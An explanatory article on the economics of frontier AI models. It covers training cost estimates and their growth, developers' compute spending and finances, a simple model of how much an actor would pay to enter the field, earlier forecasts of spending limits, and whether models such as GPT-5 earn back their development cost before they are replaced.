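# What different actors would pay to train frontier AI models: expected revenue, financing and talent

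## The cost of training a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The leading examples are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images, and produce text or computer code. Few organisations build them, largely because they are so expensive. How much a company, a startup, a non-profit or a government would pay to develop one depends on what it expects to gain, but any estimate has to start with the cost of a model.

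A frontier model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and adjust these parameters in small steps to improve the model's output. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. After training, the developer runs the model to answer users, a stage called inference. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers and cannot recover the money if none come. Inference costs rise and fall with use.

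### The final run and everything before it

Published figures for "the cost of training" a model often cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what comes before it: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing which ideas work, and training complete models that are never released. Development cost is the total cost of this earlier work, the final run, the data and the research staff.

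The question of who would pay such sums comes from research that Ben Cottier published in 2022 on how large language models spread from one developer to others. Cottier used a simple formula for the computing part of the cost:

Total compute cost = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the list price per operation of renting a chip running at its theoretical top speed. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, which is lower for a long contract and lower still for a developer with its own hardware. U is utilisation, the share of the chip's top speed that the engineers achieve. K is a multiplier for experiments, failed runs and later evaluation.

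The cost of training a given model depends a good deal on who is paying. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI made public in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. At the 2022 list price of Nvidia's A100 chip on Google's cloud, this would cost roughly $0.8 million with perfect utilisation and no preliminary work. A team that reached 30% utilisation, got 37% off the list price by signing for a year, and spent four dollars on preliminary work for every dollar on the final run would pay about $8.6 million. A team with its own hardware, 50% utilisation and only one dollar of preliminary work per dollar of final run would pay just under $1 million. Cottier thought that only the top laboratories could manage the cheaper combination.

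The cost of training a model also depends on when it is trained. Cottier compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which Meta built two years later to replicate it. The estimates for GPT-3 were $12 million for the final run and $49 million for all the compute in the project. For OPT-175B they were $1.7 million and $6 million. The GPT-3 estimates are loose, with a 90% confidence interval of $15 million to $130 million on the total, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that uncertainty. Most of the saving on the final run came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient and rented for a similar price in 2022. Meta's engineers could also use published methods and free software for spreading a training run over many chips.

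The cost of matching GPT-3 kept falling. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published new rules for balancing the size of a model against the amount of data. Cottier calculated that a developer who followed them could match GPT-3's performance with a third of the original operations, and that the final training run would cost about $0.3 million on hardware the developer could use directly. So a fixed level of capability becomes cheap within a few years. The cost of training frontier models has risen, however, because developers have spent the savings, and a great deal of new money, on larger runs.

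### How fast the cost grew

The most careful measurement of that rise is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Cottier was by then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. The paper estimates costs for up to 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

In their main method, Cottier and colleagues amortised the purchase price of a chip cluster, spreading it over the chips' useful life, because a developer uses a cluster for more than one model. They charged each model for the chip-hours its final run took, then added 23% for the networking that joins the chips into a cluster, and the cost of electricity. On this basis, the cost of a final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Over eight years, a rate of 2.4 compounds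 to a rise of about 1,100-fold, and the ends of the interval compound to roughly 250-fold and 8,500-fold.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues also estimated what the same training runs would have cost if the developers had rented every chip from a cloud provider. The growth rate hardly changed, at 2.6 times a year, but the costs were about twice as high on average. The growth estimate is therefore more reliable than the dollar figure for any particular model.

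For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), they also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, energy only 2–6%, and research staff the rest. Although energy is a small share of the cost, a developer still has to find enough power in one place, an estimated 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra.

In June 2024, Cottier and colleagues extended the trend to forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. They also named investment as a likely bottleneck, because developers would struggle to raise the money unless investors believed in the returns. Company budgets have since grown faster than that trend.

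### What developers spend now

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI still appears to spend more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI.

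These sums include inference, so they are not the price of a model, and part of their growth reflects more customers asking more questions. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* likewise counts research, training and inference together under compute spending. The $40 billion figure therefore does not show that the forecast of a billion-dollar run was forty times too low.

Few companies publish enough detail to split their spending totals and estimate the cost of development more closely. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The breakdowns cover different periods, and Anthropic's staff costs cannot be separated from its other spending.

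| US$ millions | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |

Compute made up about 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. Anthropic spent about $2 on inference for every $3 on R&D compute, while Z.ai, which had few paying users, spent about $1 for every $20.

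The Chinese figures come from listing documents. The Anthropic figures deserve more caution because they come from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, but they fit what it has since disclosed. In its filing for a share listing, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The press figures imply about $4.5 billion for the second half of 2025, so spending would have roughly doubled every six months.

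Only part of R&D compute spending goes into the final training runs of the models that developers release. Denain and Wu estimated that share for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, using R&D compute spending from their listing documents. They calculated the cost of each released model's final run from its number of operations, a plausible range of utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

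These percentages are uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training spending, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the final run's share at MiniMax drops to about 12%. But no reasonable correction would make the final run the larger part. Cottier put the final run at about a quarter of project compute for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The lower share at OpenAI in 2024 may mean that exploration has become a bigger part of the work, though the comparison is imperfect because a company's R&D budget also pays for research not tied to a particular model.

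A rough calculation suggests that a billion-dollar training run is well within reach. Suppose Anthropic still devoted 60% of its compute spending to R&D in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in 2025, and a tenth of that to final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. With compute spending at a yearly rate of $40 billion, it would then spend about $2.4 billion a year on final runs. If the R&D share had halved as the number of customers grew, the figure would be $1.2 billion. Either total would have to cover every model released in the year. The calculation also relies on OpenAI's ratio from two years earlier, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

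The cost of the final run understates what an organisation would have to spend to enter the field. OpenAI spent $500 million on final runs in 2024, but those runs produced usable models only because of the other $4.5 billion of R&D compute, or because of knowledge that someone else had already paid for. A budget for the final run alone would cover perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the computing a new entrant needs, and would leave out staff costs.

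The cost of training also depends on how a developer gets its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI notes. The 2024 study's rental method may therefore estimate their costs better than its amortised method, although a large customer will not pay list prices. Owning the hardware requires a large upfront investment, which an estimate in Epoch AI's collection puts at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Short-term compute costs Anthropic far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and the company named it as the main cause of an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

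In 2022, Cottier judged, with much uncertainty, that deploying a model like GPT-3 would cost about a tenth as much as developing it, even at the largest scale he considered viable. That estimate now looks too low, since Anthropic spent two-thirds as much on inference as on R&D compute in 2025. A company's yearly accounts do not show the lifetime costs of a single model, but the difference is large. Serving users now takes a substantial part of what they pay, which leaves less to recover the cost of development.

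Cottier ended the 2022 research with a list of unanswered questions, several of them about money. He asked what different actors would be willing to pay for AI systems, the most each would invest, and how much revenue systems already in use earned. He also asked how easily a startup with few resources could gain more by running a profitable AI business, how much more expensive engineers would become as training runs grew, and whether returns on investment would stay predictable. In 2022 he considered returns highly predictable because a developer could use known scaling laws to forecast how much a model would improve with more compute.

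## Willingness to pay and how it depends on expected revenue

An actor's willingness to pay for a frontier model is the most it would spend on developing one, given what it expects to gain. Outsiders cannot observe this amount, so they tend to measure the cost of a model, the money the actor could raise, or the money it has already spent instead. Each of these can differ greatly from what the actor would be willing to pay.

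The amount an actor has spent on a model gives only a lower limit on what it would be willing to pay. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023), Ben Cottier estimated that the compute for the final training run of Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google published in June 2022, cost about $3.3 million, the highest of the 124 systems in his data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $257.6 billion in 2021. Even if Minerva's true cost was several times higher, it is a poor guide to what Google would have paid for a much better model.

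A company may be able to pay far more to train a model than it is willing to. Apple is one of the most profitable companies in the world and could afford to develop a frontier model. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple instead rebuilt its AI features on models developed with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* (2026) described the company as taking a slower, more cautious approach to AI. A shortage of skilled staff may also have contributed to Apple's decision to use Google's technology.

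Many university researchers would gladly train large models if someone gave them the chips. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser studied the growth of training costs in *AI and Compute* (2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They doubted that even a planned national computing resource for American researchers could compete with the amounts of computing power that major research centres already used.

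Actors can also spend less than they are willing and able to pay, because chips and data centres take time to build. In the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked, in effect, why Anthropic had not ordered vastly more computing capacity for 2027. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered first that the world could not produce it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but has to wait one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for a project of $10 billion to $30 billion. A company's spending this year therefore partly reflects what it was willing to pay two or three years ago.

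### What goes into the estimate

A developer that treats a model as an investment can estimate its willingness to pay from six quantities:

Willingness to pay = p × (R × m × T + G) + V

Here p is the chance that the project reaches the frontier. R is captured revenue per year, the part of the model's value to users that the developer collects as payment. m is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users, which is mostly inference. T is model tenure, the number of years the model stays its developer's leading product. G is gains other than sales, such as a military advantage for a government or protection for a company's older products. V is the value that the project carries over to the next model as data, tested methods and experienced staff.

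Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of success and expects $20 billion of revenue a year, a 60% gross margin and a tenure of six months before a rival or its own next model replaces the product. Sales would bring a gross profit of $6 billion, or $4.8 billion after allowing for the risk of failure. If the project also leaves $1 billion of value for the next model and brings no other gains, the developer should pay at most $5.8 billion. With a tenure of three months, the limit falls to $3.4 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer needs to know how soon its product will be replaced.

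The revenue a developer captures is usually much smaller than the value its model provides to users. If a model saves a business $1 million a year and a rival model would save it $900,000, the business will pay at most $100,000 more for the better model. Patel argued to Amodei that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so a company without a frontier model would have little to charge for.

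R should also include only the revenue that the new model adds. A company that already sells a good model should subtract the sales it would have kept for a while without a successor. But revenue can be worth more to a developer than the cash itself. Amodei told Patel that a company with no revenue could not raise money or sign contracts for computing capacity, and so could not buy more compute the following year. This benefit belongs in V, and it may be large for a young company.

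The formula does not multiply V by p because some of V remains even if the model fails. The team still has its data and experience. But a company that runs out of money may be unable to train another model that uses them, so a cautious newcomer should count less of V than an established laboratory does.

### An illustrative model of entry

The formula treats the project as fixed, but developers choose how much to spend, and spending more should produce a better model that earns more. A simple model can include that choice. Suppose that gross profit over the model's whole tenure depends on development spending, C, as follows:

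Gross profit = k × ln(C ÷ C₀)

The formula applies when C is above a threshold, C₀. Below C₀, the model is no better than those that users can get almost free, and it earns nothing. Above it, gross profit grows with the natural logarithm (ln) of spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount, about 0.69 × k. The constant k represents the size of the opportunity and would double if yearly revenue, gross margin or tenure doubled at every level of spending.

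The developer's profit is k × ln(C ÷ C₀) − C. An extra dollar of spending raises gross profit by k ÷ C dollars, so the developer gains by spending more until C equals k. Its profit is then k × (ln(k ÷ C₀) − 1), which is positive only if k is more than e (about 2.72) times C₀.

For a newcomer that may fail, p × k replaces k in these formulas. The table gives some results for a threshold of $1 billion.

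| k, US$ billions | Chance of success | Best spending if it enters, US$ billions | Expected profit, US$ billions | Worth entering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | −0.6 | No |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 13.0 | Yes |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 39.9 | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | −0.6 | No |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |

Expected revenue determines how much a developer spends and whether it enters the market. When k rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, an established developer doubles its spending and its profit triples. When k is $2 billion, no level of spending is profitable, so a rational firm stays out instead of building a smaller model. A newcomer with a 20% chance of success faces the same loss as when k is $2 billion, even in a market where an established developer would make a $13 billion profit. The newcomer should enter only if k is above about $13.6 billion.

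The best budget is also well below the most that a developer would pay. With k at $10 billion, the developer does best by spending $10 billion but would still break even at about $36 billion. If its only option were a single project at a fixed price, it would rationally accept any price up to about $36 billion. A forecast of the most a company would pay for a model may therefore be several times higher than what it will spend.

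The developer also doesn't need to find the best budget exactly. Halving the budget from $10 billion to $5 billion reduces profit from $13.0 billion to $11.1 billion, and doubling it to $20 billion reduces profit to $10.0 billion. Two companies with the same expectations could justify budgets that differ fourfold, so an outsider cannot infer much about expected revenue from a moderate difference in spending.

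The newcomer's result also depends on having to commit the whole budget before learning whether it will succeed. Suppose instead that a $0.2 billion pilot would settle the question. In the $10 billion market, the newcomer would have a 20% chance of continuing after the pilot and earning $13.0 billion. Its expected profit after paying for the pilot would be $2.4 billion, so it would enter after all. Scaling laws make such pilots partly realistic, but they cannot predict whether customers will come.

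Amodei gave Patel a similar account of why the industry should end up with few companies. An investor who puts $100 billion into a new competitor is also betting that its staff can do everything the existing developers have learned to do. If the newcomer succeeds, it lowers everyone's profit margins, including its own. Amodei expected three or perhaps four main players, as in cloud computing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also warned that rising training costs might lead to an oligopoly at the frontier, although it expected capabilities to spread quickly afterwards as the cost of matching older models fell.

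### How far to trust the logarithm

There is good technical evidence that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of spending. Amodei told Patel that each doubling of training time adds a similar number of points to a model's scores in mathematics contests, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide range of tasks. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about the limits of AI training, says that capability is already logarithmic in data and compute, and that repeating old data makes the returns worse.

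Revenue, however, need not follow test scores. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, recalled that GPT-3 was accurate enough to power GitHub's Copilot, which writes computer code, while GPT-2 was not. GPT-3.5 was then convincing enough for the first version of ChatGPT. Each improvement made a model good enough for people to use it for a job, which created a new source of revenue. A developer that expects to fall just short of such a threshold should spend more than the logarithm suggests, and one that has just passed it should perhaps spend less.

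Anthropic's growth also does not look logarithmic at first sight. Amodei told Patel that its revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, its yearly spending on compute grew about sixteenfold, while its year-end revenue level grew more than ninetyfold. If revenue had followed a fixed logarithmic curve, it would have grown more slowly than spending.

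But this history does not settle the matter, because the curve describes what different budgets would earn at one moment, with the same customers and competitors. Between 2023 and 2025, k was rising because businesses learned to use the models and Anthropic released new products. Separating the effect of larger budgets from the rise in k would require something close to an experiment, in which similar developers served the same market with very different budgets.

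Some of these results depend on the logarithm. Suppose gross profit were instead proportional to C raised to a power a. If a is below 1, the best budget is a fixed share, a, of gross profit, so spending still rises with the market. But there is no minimum market size, because a small enough project always makes a profit. The minimum in the logarithmic case therefore comes from the threshold C₀, and the particular figure of 2.72 comes from the logarithm. If a is above 1, each dollar earns more than the one before, so the developer should spend everything it can raise. Its spending is then limited by its ability to pay, and its willingness to pay hardly matters.

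### How much compute to spend on research

Amodei used logarithmic returns to explain how a developer should divide its compute between research and serving customers. In the example he gave Patel, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and splits it evenly between the two. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company earns $50 billion in profit. He stressed that the numbers were stylised and did not describe Anthropic.

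He expected the share of compute spent on training to vary over time, but to be nowhere near 5% or 95%. He reasoned that a company that spent all its compute on training would have no revenue to buy more, while one that spent none would fall behind and lose its customers. Between these extremes, each extra dollar of training buys less improvement than the one before.

The entry model supports this, but only because it is built on the same assumption. With k at $10 billion and C₀ at $1 billion, gross profit is about $23 billion. At Amodei's ratio of $3 of revenue per $1 of inference, the developer would need $34.5 billion of revenue and $11.5 billion of inference. If all development spending went on compute, development would account for 47% of compute spending. With k ten times as large, its share would be 30%. The share changes slowly because the budget enters gross profit only as a logarithm.

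Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% of compute spent on research as a constant, and argued that if AI is progressing fast and more spending would speed it up, a company should put more than half its compute into research and accept lower profits or none. Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would make the training budget only 1.4 times as large, and that the extra $20 billion might do more good if the company spent it on inference or better engineers. Patel was not persuaded, and answered that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high".

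By Amodei's numbers, moving $20 billion from inference to training would cost the company $60 billion of revenue this year, if it had enough customers to use the inference. The better model would have to bring in at least $60 billion more gross profit later. If returns to training are logarithmic, each doubling of training would have to add about $124 billion of gross profit. A company might make this trade if it expected the next model to do the work of a large scientific staff, but not if it expected models to improve only a little each year. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. Patel's objection is therefore strongest against someone with Amodei's expectations. But a company also has to survive until the revenue arrives, which Amodei gave as a reason for restraint.

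Amodei's account fits the actual budget of a company with many customers reasonably well. Anthropic's research share in 2025 was about 60%. Z.ai's was about 95%, a share Amodei considered too high, but Z.ai got most of its money from investors rather than customers.

### Earlier forecasts of the limit

Several researchers have tried to forecast the most that anyone would spend on a training run. The most influential attempt was part of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She therefore had to estimate the price of computing, the progress of algorithms and the most a single actor would spend on a final training run.

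Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that spending would double every two years at first. She used government megaprojects as a reference for the eventual ceiling. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) explains that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took around 0.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for about four years. Cotra thought AI would be more valuable, and allowed up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP for up to five years. If spending started at $1 billion and kept doubling every two years, it would reach 1% of the 2021 US economy, or $233 billion, in about 2041. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she had spent relatively little time on this part of the report.

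Her starting figure has held up well. Epoch AI puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic's spending in late 2026 suggests it could devote one or two billion dollars a year to final runs. Her growth rate looks too low. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4 times a year, while Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4 times. Her ceiling of $233 billion remains untested. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, only about a fifth of that amount, and much of it will pay for inference.

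In a 2022 CSET report, Lohn and Musser estimated when the existing growth in training compute would become impossible to sustain. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. If that trend continued and computing prices stayed constant, the cost of training a single model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out sooner, because by December 2025 training one model would take every chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

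Lohn and Musser were right that these dates proved the trend had to break. They also expected future progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and skilled people than on huge increases in compute, but developers have since made those increases anyway, at a slower but still very fast rate. Their projection also started too high. It implied a training run of about $450 million in 2021, while Cottier, writing for Epoch AI, was 70% confident that the most expensive run that year had cost less than a tenth of that.

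They came closer with GPT-4. Before its release, they estimated that it would cost about $200 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost at "more than" $100 million, as Meyer reported. Their estimate was close partly by luck, because they had assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, and reports of the real one range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion.

Cottier's forecast, published in January 2023, shows how hard it is to correct a trend by judgement. He combined two historical growth rates to get 0.39 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or about 2.5 times. He thought this too fast to last, partly because of the arguments of Cotra and of Lohn and Musser, and halved it to 0.2, or about 1.6 times a year. Starting from a best guess of $380 million for the largest training run in 2025, he expected spending to reach 1% of US GDP in 2040, with a 90% confidence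 interval from 2033 to 2062. He and his colleagues later measured growth almost exactly equal to his original rate. At that rate, spending would grow from $380 million in 2025 to 1% of US GDP in about 2032.

He checked the ceiling against revenue. A $200 billion training run would have used up most of Alphabet's 2021 revenue, which he considered implausible at the time. He put the chance of such a run by 2035 at more than 10% but no more than 50%, depending on how much revenue AI generated. This was an informal judgement, and Epoch AI listed the relationship between investment and AI revenue as a subject for future work.

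Lennart Heim, who studied the governance of computing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s. Meyer reported that training costs were roughly tripling each year, and at that rate a cost of $100 million in 2023 would grow to about $27 trillion in 2034 or 2035. Heim did not expect this to happen. He said that to justify spending even 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

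Amodei's prediction was much bolder. According to Meyer, he suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. His company, Anthropic, spent less than $7 billion on all its compute in 2025, including inference, and did not pay for a $10 billion model that year.

*Slowdown After 2028* links the limit more directly to what AI can do. It projects that the trend would require a $140 billion training system in 2028, which it calls borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030. These figures cover the whole computing system, which a developer can use for many training runs, so they are not comparable with the cost of one model. The essay considers funding for the larger system doubtful unless AI has passed enough capability thresholds by then. If funding stopped growing, training compute would grow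 only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55.

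## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

An AI company can lose money every year even though each of its models earns a profit. Amodei gave Patel a stylised example in which a company spends $1 billion on training a model. The following year, the model brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $2 billion after training costs. In that same year, the company spends $10 billion on training the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion.

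The essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) quotes another version, which Amodei gave to Stripe co-founder John Collison. In this version, each model costs ten times as much as the one before ($100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion) and earns twice its training cost in the following year. The company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third.

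Both examples follow the same rule. Suppose that each model costs g times as much as the one before, and that in the year after training it earns r times its own cost in gross profit. Then:

Company's result for the year = (r − g) × cost of the previous model

A model pays for itself if r is more than 1, but the company makes a profit only if r is more than g. In the example Amodei gave Patel, r is 3 and g is 10. With the same r, the company would break even if costs only tripled from one model to the next.

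The argument assumes that the cost of a single model can be measured, although models share much of their research. It also assumes that the model keeps selling for long enough, which is a full year in these examples, and that a model costing ten times as much will earn ten times as much. If the newest model earns less than expected, the combined profits on all earlier models cover little of its cost, only about 11% when r is 2 and g is 10.

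Amodei told Collison that the growth in costs could end in two ways. If models cannot get any larger, the company no longer has to pay for larger successors and becomes very profitable. If models stop improving, it takes a one-time loss on what it has already spent. That loss could be several times the total profit from its earlier models.

Patel objected that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for only about two months before it lost its margin. Amodei replied that training costs cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Compute is tripling each year, while he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by 10% to 20% a year. Eventually each model would cost about as much as the last, so g would be close to 1 and a modest return on each model would be enough. This is reasonable about the long run, but it doesn't show that today's models earn back their cost.

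### OpenAI's GPT-5

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They published their estimates through Epoch AI in January and revised them in March, with a higher figure for inference costs and a lower one for marketing. They counted everything OpenAI sold during those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions and access to older models, because its finances are known only for the company as a whole.

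OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth in between, Sevilla and colleagues put revenue during GPT-5's four-month tenure at about $6 billion. They estimated inference costs from a reported gross margin of 33% on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models that year. They assigned this cost in proportion to revenue, which gave about $4 billion for the four months. Gross profit was therefore about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it, before any research costs.

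One estimate of GPT-5's development cost puts OpenAI's research spending in 2025 at about $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff and $1 billion for data. It assumes that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in mid-April. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between then and GPT-5's release in August, and GPT-5 had earned back only two-fifths of that sum when its successor arrived.

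At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, earning back $5 billion takes ten months. The table shows how the payback period changes with the assumptions. The margins of 25% and 45% are the ends of the 90% confidence interval that Sevilla and colleagues calculated.

| Assumption | Research cost, US$ billions | Gross profit per month, US$ billions | Months to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10 |
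| Unrounded figures | 5.3 | 0.43 | 12 |
| Gross margin of 45% | 5.3 | 0.66 | 8 |
| Gross margin of 25% | 5.3 | 0.37 | 14 |
| Only half the research was for GPT-5 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 6 |

All of these periods are longer than the four months GPT-5 had. OpenAI's revenue was still growing, which would have shortened them, but some of that growth depended on GPT-5.2. Sevilla and colleagues also treated GPT-5.2 as part of the same product as GPT-5. By March 2026 the two models together had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, compared with more than $7 billion spent on research. They thought the two might break even with three more months of sales.

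The research cost is the weakest part of the estimate, because shared research can't be divided cleanly among models. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models probably helped it build GPT-5, which is a reason to count more than four months of work. But some of the research in those months was for later models or led nowhere. GPT-5 would have broken even before it was replaced only if its share was less than about 40% of the four months' research and none of the earlier work.

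The answer also depends heavily on whether to count only final training runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the share was similar in 2025, all its final runs that year cost roughly $0.8 billion, which GPT-5 alone easily earned back. Amodei's claim is therefore probably true of GPT-5 if it refers only to the final run, but probably false if it refers to the full cost of development.

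GPT-5's short time on the market hurt its returns more than its low margin did. Suppose the model in Amodei's example had a gross margin of 30% instead of 75%. It would still earn $1.2 billion in a year, slightly more than it cost to train. If it also sold for only four months, it would earn $0.4 billion and lose most of the investment. With a 75% margin and four months of sales, it would just break even.

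Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much better for Amodei's case. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, as Nolan reported, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute. Even if all of that compute had gone on serving customers, about $7 billion would have been left. At that rate, Anthropic would cover its entire compute bill for the first half of the year, $8.9 billion including inference, in less than four months. Research also requires staff and data, which at OpenAI added about two-thirds to the cost of R&D compute. The same addition would lengthen Anthropic's payback to a little over six months. The true figure is probably shorter, because this calculation counts the first half's inference as research and the third quarter's research as inference.

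GPT-5 may be a poor guide to whether other developers' models earn back their cost. OpenAI uses 40% to 50% of its inference compute to serve free users. Anthropic depends far more on businesses, which provide 80% of its revenue according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026).

### Why a developer may accept the loss

A model that loses money can still be worth developing. Sevilla and colleagues point out that GPT-5 showed progress, which attracts customers and investors, and that its research probably helps OpenAI build later models. In the formula for willingness to pay, these benefits belong in V, the value carried over to the next model. GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of its research cost, so it was worth developing if V was at least $3 billion. This condition isn't very demanding, since OpenAI spent more than that on research every three months in 2025.

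But this value depends on a later model making money. For several years, a developer can justify each loss by pointing to the next model, but the losses get larger each time, and eventually one model has to earn enough to cover the losses on the others.

Sevilla and colleagues compare OpenAI with Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually, and they estimate that advertising to ChatGPT's free users could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. The top of that range would have paid for all of OpenAI's research in 2025. But the comparison is loose, because Uber did not have to replace its main product every few months. Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledge that growth alone will not produce a profit if research costs rise as fast as revenue.

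GPT-5's $6 billion of revenue also overstates what the model added, because OpenAI would have kept some of those sales for a while with its older models. Even OpenAI can only estimate how many customers it would have lost to rivals without GPT-5.

### How long a model keeps its customers

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top position on a combined index of benchmarks for about a year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Since April 2024 the top model has changed much more often. Use has shifted just as quickly. The paper studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February of that year.

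Anthropic's revenue also depends on recent models. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026), Azhar used the company's share-listing filing and found that more than 80% of current revenue came from models six months old or less. Customers adopt new models quickly enough to make such short lives workable. Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, that use of a new model rises rapidly and then settles within weeks.

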